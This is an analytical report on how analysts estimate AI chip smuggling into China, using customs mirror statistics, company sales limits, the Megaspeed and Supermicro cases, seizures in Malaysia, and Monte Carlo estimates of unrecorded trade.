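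These sales limit any estimate from customs data, because countries together can't have imported and kept more chips than the sellers delivered. If an analyst's national totals add up to more than the companies sold, the analyst has counted some chips twice or mistaken other goods for AI chips. The comparison has to be in chips or H100e, because a legitimate dollar total for servers can exceed the chip companies' revenue once Dell and others add components and their own profit.

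The limit is itself an estimate. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of Nvidia's computing revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It also treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as zero, which slightly inflates its count of H100s. Google's chips are harder to count, because Google buys them through Broadcom and does not disclose how many. Epoch AI infers the number from Broadcom's statements to investors and an estimated production cost. It puts Broadcom's shipments at about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in three months, but their combined computing power had doubled.

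The limit also rises quickly. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* that Epoch AI's worldwide total passed 15 million H100e in January 2026. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, comparing a customs total with a sales total from three months later makes the limit about 35% too high. A later Epoch AI analysis found slower growth in new capacity, with the computing power sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

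### Why revenue by country misleads

Nvidia now assigns revenue by where its direct customer is headquartered, but a company can also assign it by billing address or place of delivery. If an American cloud company buys servers from Nvidia for its Malaysian data centre through a purchasing office in Singapore, Nvidia assigns the revenue to the United States. The same revenue would be assigned to Singapore by billing address and to Malaysia by place of delivery. If the cloud company buys the servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer instead, the manufacturer is Nvidia's direct customer, so Nvidia assigns the revenue to Taiwan.

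Customs records can be compared only with figures based on where chips are delivered, and only for the first delivery. A high invoice-based figure for Singapore could reflect regional purchasing offices, data centres in Singapore or diversion to China. The first two were lawful, and companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026.

China's figures are more informative, because for several years Nvidia made separate chips for that market. When the A800 and H800 were legal, China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue from February 2024 to April 2025, but its estimated share of computing power was much smaller. Thirteen per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2025 is $13.3 billion, enough to buy about 1.1 million H20s at a typical price. Those chips are equivalent to about 163,000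 H100s, or 4 to 5% of the computing power Nvidia sold that year at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

Since Nvidia's accounts leave out later resales, China's share of sales is a floor for its share of Nvidia's chips.

Unlike customs totals, export licences name the chip and the buyer. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, including 75,000 of Nvidia's H200s for Alibaba. But a licence only permits a shipment. Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the data list orders for Alibaba, Tencent and others as "not shipped", and that Nvidia says it has stopped sending licensed Hopper chips to China. If the approved chips are mostly comparable to the H200, an analyst who mistook approvals for deliveries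 would add almost 900,000 H100e to their estimate of China's stock. That is nearly a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies can use.

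## Do the chips stay in the country that first imports them?

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia surged in 2025, which shows that a lot of computer equipment went there first, but not whether it stayed. To find out, analysts compare Malaysia's recorded exports to other countries with those countries' recorded imports from Malaysia. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics because the two figures should match.

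### Why honest records disagree

The two figures almost never match, even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells $100 million worth of ordinary servers to a dealer in Singapore, who sells them to a company in Shanghai. The factory names Singapore, the last stop it knows of, as the destination. Chinese customs generally assigns imports to the country where the goods were made, so it records the servers as coming from Malaysia. China's statistics then show $100 million of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's show no exports to China.

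Traders can store and re-route cargo in free-trade zones without paying local duties. Goods in such a zone are technically not yet imported, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). They may therefore never appear in the country's trade figures, although the next country counts them in full.

Export and import figures also differ for more routine reasons. Exporting countries usually value goods at the port of departure, while importing countries add freight and insurance. A shipment that leaves in December may clear customs in January, so the two countries count it in different years. Their customs services may also give the same machine different codes, as the US and Taiwan did in July 2025.

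Exporting and importing countries' records also differ widely in ordinary trade. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, compares China's recorded exports to the US with the imports that the US records from China. The US figure is lower, and the gap grew by $25 billion in a single year. For trade with Vietnam, the US figure is higher, though the gap is smaller. Tariffs are a likely cause, since they give importers a reason to understate the value of Chinese goods or declare them as another country's.

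### The missing exports from Malaysia to China

Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records (Juniewicz, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China, but doesn't claim that the records prove it.

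Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Someone taking restricted chips out of Malaysia has a reason to hide them from US investigators. The buyer in China has much less to fear, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI. China discourages purchases of American AI chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the authorities often ignore them. An exporter could therefore misdescribe a server when it leaves Malaysia, while the importer declares it accurately in China.

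Exporters had less reason to deceive Malaysian officials for most of this period. *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of advanced US AI chips only on 14 July 2025. Before then, the risk in declaring the chips truthfully was mainly that US officials could use the declaration as evidence.

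Freight and insurance explain almost none of the gap. Even at 10% of the value of the goods, which would be a lot for servers, they would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to only $0.66 billion. Shipping delays don't explain much either. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a delay of one month would typically move about that much from one period to another. The delay would have to be 20 months to account for the whole $3.2 billion.

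Differences in customs codes could be large enough to explain the gap. If Malaysian customs recorded complete servers as computer parts, the missing exports would appear in its figures under another code. An analyst can test this by adding the related codes together for both countries, as the Federal Reserve economists did for the US and Taiwan. Even if this closed the gap, the exporters could still have been smuggling, because declaring servers as parts is also a way to hide them.

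The country-of-origin rule poses a more serious problem for the smuggling explanation. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, and the ordinary servers it makes and sells through Singapore or Hong Kong would appear in China's figures as Malaysian. Malaysia's recorded server exports to those two places would limit how much of the gap such sales could explain. A smuggled server assembled in Taiwan and shipped through Kuala Lumpur would still count as Taiwanese, so a truthful Chinese import declaration would list it under Taiwan, outside the gap. If smuggled Taiwanese servers make up most of the $3.2 billion, importers must have declared Malaysia as their origin. They might have done so because the servers were assembled or altered there, or because they wrongly gave the last port as the origin.

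Free-trade zones could also account for the whole gap by explaining why Malaysia didn't count the servers, but whether the trade was legal would still depend on which chips the servers contained. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a US licence, so servers with H20s or ordinary processors could have passed through a Malaysian zone legally.

The average price per server would help to show whether the shipments contained ordinary servers or AI servers. A total of $3.8 billion would buy 760,000 ordinary servers at $5,000 each, or about 14,000 AI servers at $270,000 each. Malaysia certainly received enough equipment from Taiwan to supply these shipments.

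The gap is therefore good evidence that many servers reached China without appearing in Malaysia's figures as exports to China, but weaker evidence that they contained restricted chips. A reported pause in shipments may provide a better test. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) says Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, after the US tightened its licensing rules on 19 November. If most of the gap consists of re-exported AI servers, China's recorded imports from Malaysia should fall once dealers run out of stock. Imports of ordinary servers made in Malaysia should continue much as before.

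### What $3.2 billion would buy

Two alleged smuggling cases in Epoch AI's database provide prices for estimating how many chips the $3.2 billion gap might represent. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI puts the servers' capacity at about 141,000 H100e, or just under $18,000 per H100e. About half of the chips were B200s, which cost less per unit of computing power than H100s. The other case, involving a firm called Aperia, included only H100s, at $25,000 each. At these two prices, $3.2 billion would buy between 128,000 and 178,000 H100e.

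That range allows for different mixes of chips, but it assumes that every dollar of the gap was spent on restricted AI hardware. It also assumes that Chinese importers declared roughly the price the server manufacturer charged. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times that price, and an importer might declare the resale price instead. The next table shows how much these assumptions affect the estimate.

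| What the $3.2 billion bought | Price per H100e | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A mix like the one in the Supermicro case | $18,000 | 178,000 |
| H100s only | $25,000 | 128,000 |
| Either of these, at twice the manufacturer's price | $36,000–50,000 | 64,000–89,000 |
| H20s only | $80,000 | 40,000 |
| Ordinary servers | none | 0 |

If an importer understated the value to save tax, the true figure would be higher. Even the highest figure in the table is only about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. Adding the gap to Epoch AI's list of alleged cases could count some servers twice. That list includes chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia.

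### Records of single shipments

The record of a single shipment sometimes shows what was in the servers, which national totals can't. Commercial trade databases collect customs declarations and freight bills from countries that release or sell them. A typical entry gives the date, sender, receiver, description, customs code, quantity, weight and declared value. Subscribers can search for a chip's name or for everything a company has shipped.

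These databases have large gaps. Many customs services keep company names confidential, and a country that releases no company records won't appear in the results, however many chips pass through it. The US makes cargo manifests public for ships but not for aircraft, and expensive servers often travel by air.

All Eyes on Wagner, a group of investigators who work from public records, used export data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. A Vietnamese company sent 8 A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October 2024 to ELB International in Hong Kong, which the group traced to an electronics manufacturer in Suzhou. Those 24 chips have about as much computing power as 7.6 H100s.

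Shipment descriptions can be unreliable. In the same investigation, one consignment flown from Malaysia to China in early 2025 was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that does not exist. The label joins the name of Nvidia's gaming cards to that of a data-centre chip. The sender may have meant to disguise H100s, or a clerk may have combined two product names by mistake, so it is unclear whether the boxes held H100s or gaming cards. The entry named a freight forwarder as the sender, so the investigators could not identify the supplier.

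Trade records also rarely show one machine's whole journey. For a 2024 New York Times investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. That is good reason to investigate the company, but without serial numbers, these records can't show whether the servers that reached Beijing were the ones from Taiwan.

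The 50 shipments that C4ADS reported in 2026 took place between 2023 and 2025 and were worth about $13.4 million in total. They averaged $268,000 each, about the price of one eight-chip H100 server, but the value was spread unevenly. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips on one day in March 2025. If that day's records had been missing from the database, the total would have been $4.7 million.

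Some of the shipments contained AD102 chips, which Nvidia also uses in gaming cards. Some of the most valuable shipments had suspiciously round declared values and no recorded weight or freight cost. An eight-chip server is far heavier than a single accelerator card, so the weights would have helped show which was shipped. ELB International was one of the two main Hong Kong importers in these records too, so some of C4ADS's shipments may be the same ones that All Eyes on Wagner found.

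The $3.2 billion gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures is about 240 times C4ADS's total, even though C4ADS also covered Vietnam, India and an extra year. C4ADS could count only chips named in the records it could search, so its total would be small even if smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth. It would also be small if most of the gap were ordinary servers. C4ADS's findings show that restricted chips travelled these routes, but they don't help determine what makes up the gap.

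### The servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a consignment in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, the paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination. Investigators believed the servers needed a permit to leave Malaysia and were going to another Asian country, which the investigators did not name.

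The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* gives the value of the seized servers as $12.93 million, or about $180,000 each. That is well below the 2023 price of an eight-chip H100 server, so these servers may have held fewer or older chips, or the valuation may be too low. If each server held eight H100s, the shipment amounted to 576 H100e.

If the officers had let the consignment through, both national totals and shipment-level databases would have been wrong. A database search for "H100" would not have found an entry for "computer components", and a search under the customs codes for servers would probably have missed it too. The country that sent the servers would have recorded an export of parts to Malaysia. Malaysia might have recorded nothing, because the goods never left the free-trade zone, or it might have recorded parts again. If the final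 buyer had declared them as servers but wrongly named Malaysia as their origin, the destination country would have recorded $13 million of server imports from Malaysia with no matching Malaysian exports. If the buyer had named the country where they were made, they would not have counted as imports from Malaysia.

Adding the codes for servers and parts together removes honest differences in classification. But if Malaysia had recorded these falsely described servers as exports of parts, adding the codes would also have removed the only sign that something was wrong.

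In October 2026, officers at the same airport seized another 30 servers with a similar false description, worth $12.2 million. These servers were worth about $400,000 each, so they were more likely to contain Blackwell chips. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked both seizures to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values all seizures linked to that network at more than $25 million, which is less than 1% of the gap in the 2024–25 figures. Smugglers would have needed about ten consignments a month of the size seized in June to move $3.2 billion worth of servers in two years.

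There is firmer evidence that at least one AI system left Malaysia. The Rakyat Post reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with the required export permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The rack would be worth roughly $2.6 million to $3.5 million, based on prices for complete GB200 racks, which are similar. That is about a fifth to a quarter of the total value C4ADS found in three years of shipments. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose its other Malaysian buyers so that officials can check what happened to their chips.

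## Can a buyer's purchases be matched with the chips it has installed?

Gigabyte could trace its rack to Shanghai because it had the serial numbers. Outside investigators rarely have them, so they compare totals. They take the number of chips a company bought and subtract those at its data centres and any it can account for elsewhere. This method, which accountants call reconciliation, shows how many chips remain unexplained.

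Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 7,000 of them in its data centre. The company shows the inspector 2,000 more in a warehouse and an invoice for 600 that it lawfully sold to another firm. That leaves 400 chips unexplained, but someone who knew only the first two numbers would report 3,000 missing. Published figures usually don't subtract stored and resold chips, because doing so depends on the company's help.

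### The gap at Megaspeed

The largest public example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities are investigating. In 2023 it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba is one of its main customers. Thairath Online notes that US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips outside China at the time, so Megaspeed had a lawful reason to buy many of them.

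Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November. More than half were Blackwell chips. According to the news aggregator Crypto News Navigator, the figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. But Epoch AI quotes a passage of the Bloomberg report saying that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 chips.

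The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. At the average import price of $34,000, they would be worth $1.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of these chips at about 111,000 H100e, though under its model it is possible that none were diverted.

Some of the chips may have arrived after Nvidia inspected Megaspeed. The import total runs to November 2025, and Megaspeed has said only that Nvidia was among those who inspected it in the six months before 23 December. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that large imports continued after June 2025, when Nvidia says it cut the company off. At $34,000 each, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips. Even if all of them arrived by November and Nvidia saw none of them, timing would explain less than half of the gap.

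Other chips may have been in storage until a data centre had enough power for them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 50,000 chips would need more than 80 megawatts before cooling. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed, which would have powered about 40,000 Blackwell chips. Megaspeed might therefore have bought chips for space it never got, but a planned lease doesn't show that the chips existed. Storage is also the easiest explanation for a company to prove, because it can show the chips in the warehouse.

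The two totals may also cover different equipment. Nvidia's figure is for servers that Megaspeed owned at the sites Nvidia catalogued, so it would leave out chips that Megaspeed imported for another owner, lawfully resold or kept elsewhere. The import total could be too high, because any chips that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would appear in both countries' records.

A difference in counting units could account for the whole gap, but the prices make this unlikely. Nvidia has sometimes counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately. If the import total counted dies and Nvidia's inventory counted packages, 50,000 Blackwell packages and 36,000 Hopper chips would produce both figures. But if each Hopper chip cost $34,000, Megaspeed would have paid nearly $68,000 for each Blackwell package, and estimates for complete GB200 racks go no higher than $49,000 per package.

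Several explanations for a gap between purchases and installed chips could be true at once, including diversion. If the gap were 50,000 chips, and 15,000 had arrived too late for the inventory and another 15,000 were in storage, 20,000 would still be missing.

### The replies from Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement on 23 December 2025, it said it had undergone "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia, and that these had found no evidence of illicit transfers. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the ministry has since rejected that account, saying it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. The ministry described any visits as part of its regular monitoring of data centres.

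Huang's claim that Nvidia had counted every GPU deployed at Megaspeed does not explain the difference between purchases and installed chips either, because a count of deployed chips leaves out any that were still in boxes or had left the company. To show that no chips were missing, Nvidia would have to check its count against everything Megaspeed had bought.

Nvidia's sales records would not be enough to match Megaspeed's purchases with its installed chips, because Megaspeed bought many of its chips from other companies. World Trade Scanner reports that most of an early $2 billion in purchases came through Aivres, the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer under US sanctions. Epoch AI lists both Aivres and Nvidia as Megaspeed's suppliers. Nvidia's accounts show the chips Aivres bought as sales to Aivres, so an investigator also needs Aivres's records.

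### What investigators had established by December 2026

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed the criminal investigation into Megaspeed in November 2026. The Commerce Department had begun looking into the company in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the lead. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement announces no charges and doesn't identify the items under investigation.

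On 23 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, over possible diversion of chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. The US can blacklist a company without a conviction, so the listing does not show where the chips went.

Singapore and Malaysia were also still trying to find out where the hardware had gone. CNA reports that, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore police want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that his country had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix. Three days later, his ministry said it was working with customs to check whether any of the company's chips had been re-exported.

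Malaysian police began a broader inquiry earlier, in April 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that they are investigating whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the home minister declined to say whether the police had found evidence.

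Reporters have learned more about Megaspeed's purchases than about its installed chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the company's purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* summarises a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted shipments to Megaspeed, but the joint statement does not mention such permission. If Nvidia is right, those imports were lawful, but investigators would still need a new inventory to see whether the chips were installed.

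Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which carries the Reuters report, says the contracts include equipment orders, customers' deposits, data-centre agreements and loans. The total is almost three times the value of the recorded imports, but the difference doesn't prove that Megaspeed hid chips. If a customer paid a deposit for some servers and Megaspeed then ordered the same servers from a supplier, adding the two contracts would count them twice. Megaspeed may also have cancelled some orders or not yet received the goods.

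Individual entries can be more useful than the total. One lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another lists a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a 72-chip rack. If each system is one of these racks, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips, nearly as many as Nvidia catalogued at all the sites. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both amounts as deposits and also reports an $804 million order for GB300 systems, a later Blackwell model, from a supplier linked to Inspur.

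Both Apex entries were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China. Reuters found nothing in the papers showing that hardware reached China or who eventually used it.

### The Supermicro indictment

Prosecutors have made a more specific claim about servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 they charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, they allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants worked with brokers to send servers on to China. Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1 in the indictment, and Epoch AI thinks it is not Megaspeed.

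Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which prosecutors specify that $510 million worth reached China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege in the indictment that Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was ordering, and that "most of the servers" it ordered went to China. At Epoch AI's average price for this case, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100e, half of the purchases to 70,000, and all of them to 141,000.

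Investigators can compare a company's purchases with the number of chips its buildings and power supply can support, without counting the chips it has installed. If it bought more, the surplus went somewhere else, but prosecutors need other evidence to show that it went to China.

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, and the judge set the trial for 2 November 2026 (ServerNews, *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*). In October Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the US (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw still denied the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was at large when the charges were announced.

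Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that the scheme never happened. It does not settle whether Liaw is guilty or, by itself, establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct broke its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in May that an internal investigation was under way and that the company had received a second subpoena from the US securities regulator.

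### Why the inspections did not expose it

Supermicro's compliance staff inspected Company-1's premises before the charges, and prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived them about what was there. Finding roughly the right number of machines at a site does not confirm that they are the ones the company bought. An inspector can confirm that only by comparing serial numbers from the factory with those on working equipment.

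The inspectors also worked for the seller, Supermicro, which stood to lose a lot of business if they found a problem with the buyer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company. The accused also included a member of Supermicro's board, who would have been well placed to influence how the company dealt with the buyer.

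The paperwork may have been no more independent than the inspections. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. The nine included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the same people can influence both the purchase records and the inspection, agreement between the two proves very little.

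Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. Anyone relying on public information would still have counted Company-1 as an ordinary buyer until then.

The same doubts apply to Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips at Megaspeed. If Nvidia read the serial numbers of working machines, the count is strong evidence that those chips were there that day. If it mostly counted servers and racks by sight, the real number could be lower and the gap larger than 50,000.

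### Plans, orders and deliveries

When nobody can inspect a site, analysts use procurement and construction documents. These may record a plan to obtain chips, a purchase, or possession, and the number of chips can fall sharply from one stage to the next.

Hao Global, an American buyer, is a clear example because the figures come from a guilty plea. The Wire China reports that its operator, Hsu, initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from the case, the number believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China. Using the original order would have made the diversion look about four times as large. Lenovo said it had made a standard sale within the US to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicated that Lenovo took part in the diversion. Because the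 sale was domestic, it would not have created an export record.

Law enforcement can also stop chips after someone has bought them. Fortune describes two alleged attempts that US authorities disrupted, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips. An analyst working only from the purchase documents would have counted both as deliveries.

Construction plans come earlier still. Bloomberg has reported on planned data centres in China's deserts that would need about 115,000 Nvidia chips, which is over 80% of CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. At $22,000 to $30,000 each, that many H100s would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The plans are good evidence that developers wanted American chips and thought they might get them, but not that the chips arrived. A developer may name a sought-after chip to win approval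 or attract investors, then install fewer chips or Chinese ones. A finished building with a large power connection would show that someone had spent money on the project, but it could hold American or Chinese chips.

Procurement records from public institutions are better evidence of a purchase. A tender notice only invites offers, but an award names a supplier and a price, and a university has little reason to fabricate an award. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in multimillion-dollar contracts that also covered other goods. The institutions had bought the chips through companies without credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Separately, ServerNews mentions that four Chinese universities linked to the military had obtained restricted Supermicro servers.

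Even an award doesn't prove delivery, because the supplier may fail to find the chips or may substitute other models. A signed acceptance report that lists serial numbers would be much stronger evidence, because the manufacturer could check those numbers against its own sales records.

| Evidence | Example | Chips | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction plans | Desert data centres | about 115,000 | Developers intended to install them |
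| Purchase agreement | Hao Global's order | over 7,000 | A buyer agreed to pay for them |
| Procurement records | C4ADS's search | 56 | Chinese institutions bought them |
| Plea deal | Hao Global's shipments | 1,776 | They are believed to have reached China |
| Serial-number match | Gigabyte's rack | 72 | They were in a Shanghai data centre |

The rows describe different chips, except for the two for Hao Global, so they don't show that only 72 of the 115,000 arrived.

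Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, a trivial amount of training capacity. But C4ADS searched only about six months of government records, and private companies, which build most of China's large AI models, don't have to publish their purchases in the same way. A news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, also cites an unnamed source who said that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities. If that is right, C4ADS's 56 chips would average no more than about two per seller, so its search probably missed most of the trade.

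## How many chips move without being recorded?

Searches of public documents find only a small part of the trade in restricted chips, so researchers have to estimate its total size. CNAS published an estimate in 2025, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI followed in April 2026. All three used Monte Carlo simulation.

Suppose an analyst believes that between 50 and 100 dealers sell smuggled chips and that each sells between 200 and 2,000 a year. The total could then be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000 chips a year, but both extremes are unlikely because each would require the number of dealers and the sales per dealer to be at the same end of their ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from each range, multiplies the two, and repeats this thousands of times. Half of the results fall below the median, and the 90% range is what remains after dropping the lowest and highest 5%.

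ChinaTalk used 200,000 repetitions. More repetitions make the distribution smoother but add no evidence about dealers, so the estimate can only be as good as the ranges the analyst chose.

### Starting from the alleged cases

Epoch AI makes two estimates of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 and combines them. The first is based on diversion, the point at which chips leave lawful trade. It starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, the smallest of which involves a college student with six A100s. Together the cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of that capacity.

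The researchers first reduce this total, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They assume that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers arrived, as did anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. They also assume that reports are about 80% accurate overall, with a 90% range of 61 to 94%. They then divide the reduced total by the share of smuggling they think has been reported.

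A hand calculation gives a fair idea of how this works. Taking the middle of the ranges for the two large cases and the other ten cases in full gives about 191,000 H100e, and 80% of that is 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

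Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate: 10 to 80% with a median of 25% in the main text, and 10 to 60% with a median of 24.5% in a footnote. The difference matters only at the low end of the hand calculation, which is 190,000 using the main text's range and 255,000 using the footnote's.

A larger problem is that nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling authorities detect. The researchers drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. They expect investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 15% or 50%. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they normally miss, but nobody has published a similar check of exported chips.

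In the hand calculation, a detection rate of 25% implies that another 460,000 H100e reached China unnoticed, more than three times the capacity of all the servers in the Supermicro case. If large schemes are much easier to detect than small ones, there may be no large ones left to find, and the true total would be lower. Any investigations that are still secret would imply a higher total.

### Starting from the dealers

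The second estimate is based on resale within China. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, using ranges that come largely from CNAS.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. Some of the others may have had nothing to sell, and several may have been run by the same dealer, while the largest dealers may not advertise. CNAS therefore assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

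The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, or 120,000 chips a year. The two low ends give about 8,000 chips and the two high ends 1.8 million. Most of the uncertainty is in the sales per dealer. CNAS's tally of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year, the bottom of its range. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips. CNAS went higher because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, though it acknowledges that reporters are more likely to hear about large deals. The estimate depends heavily on how common large deals are. It would be too high if dealers often sold to one another, since the same chips would be counted twice.

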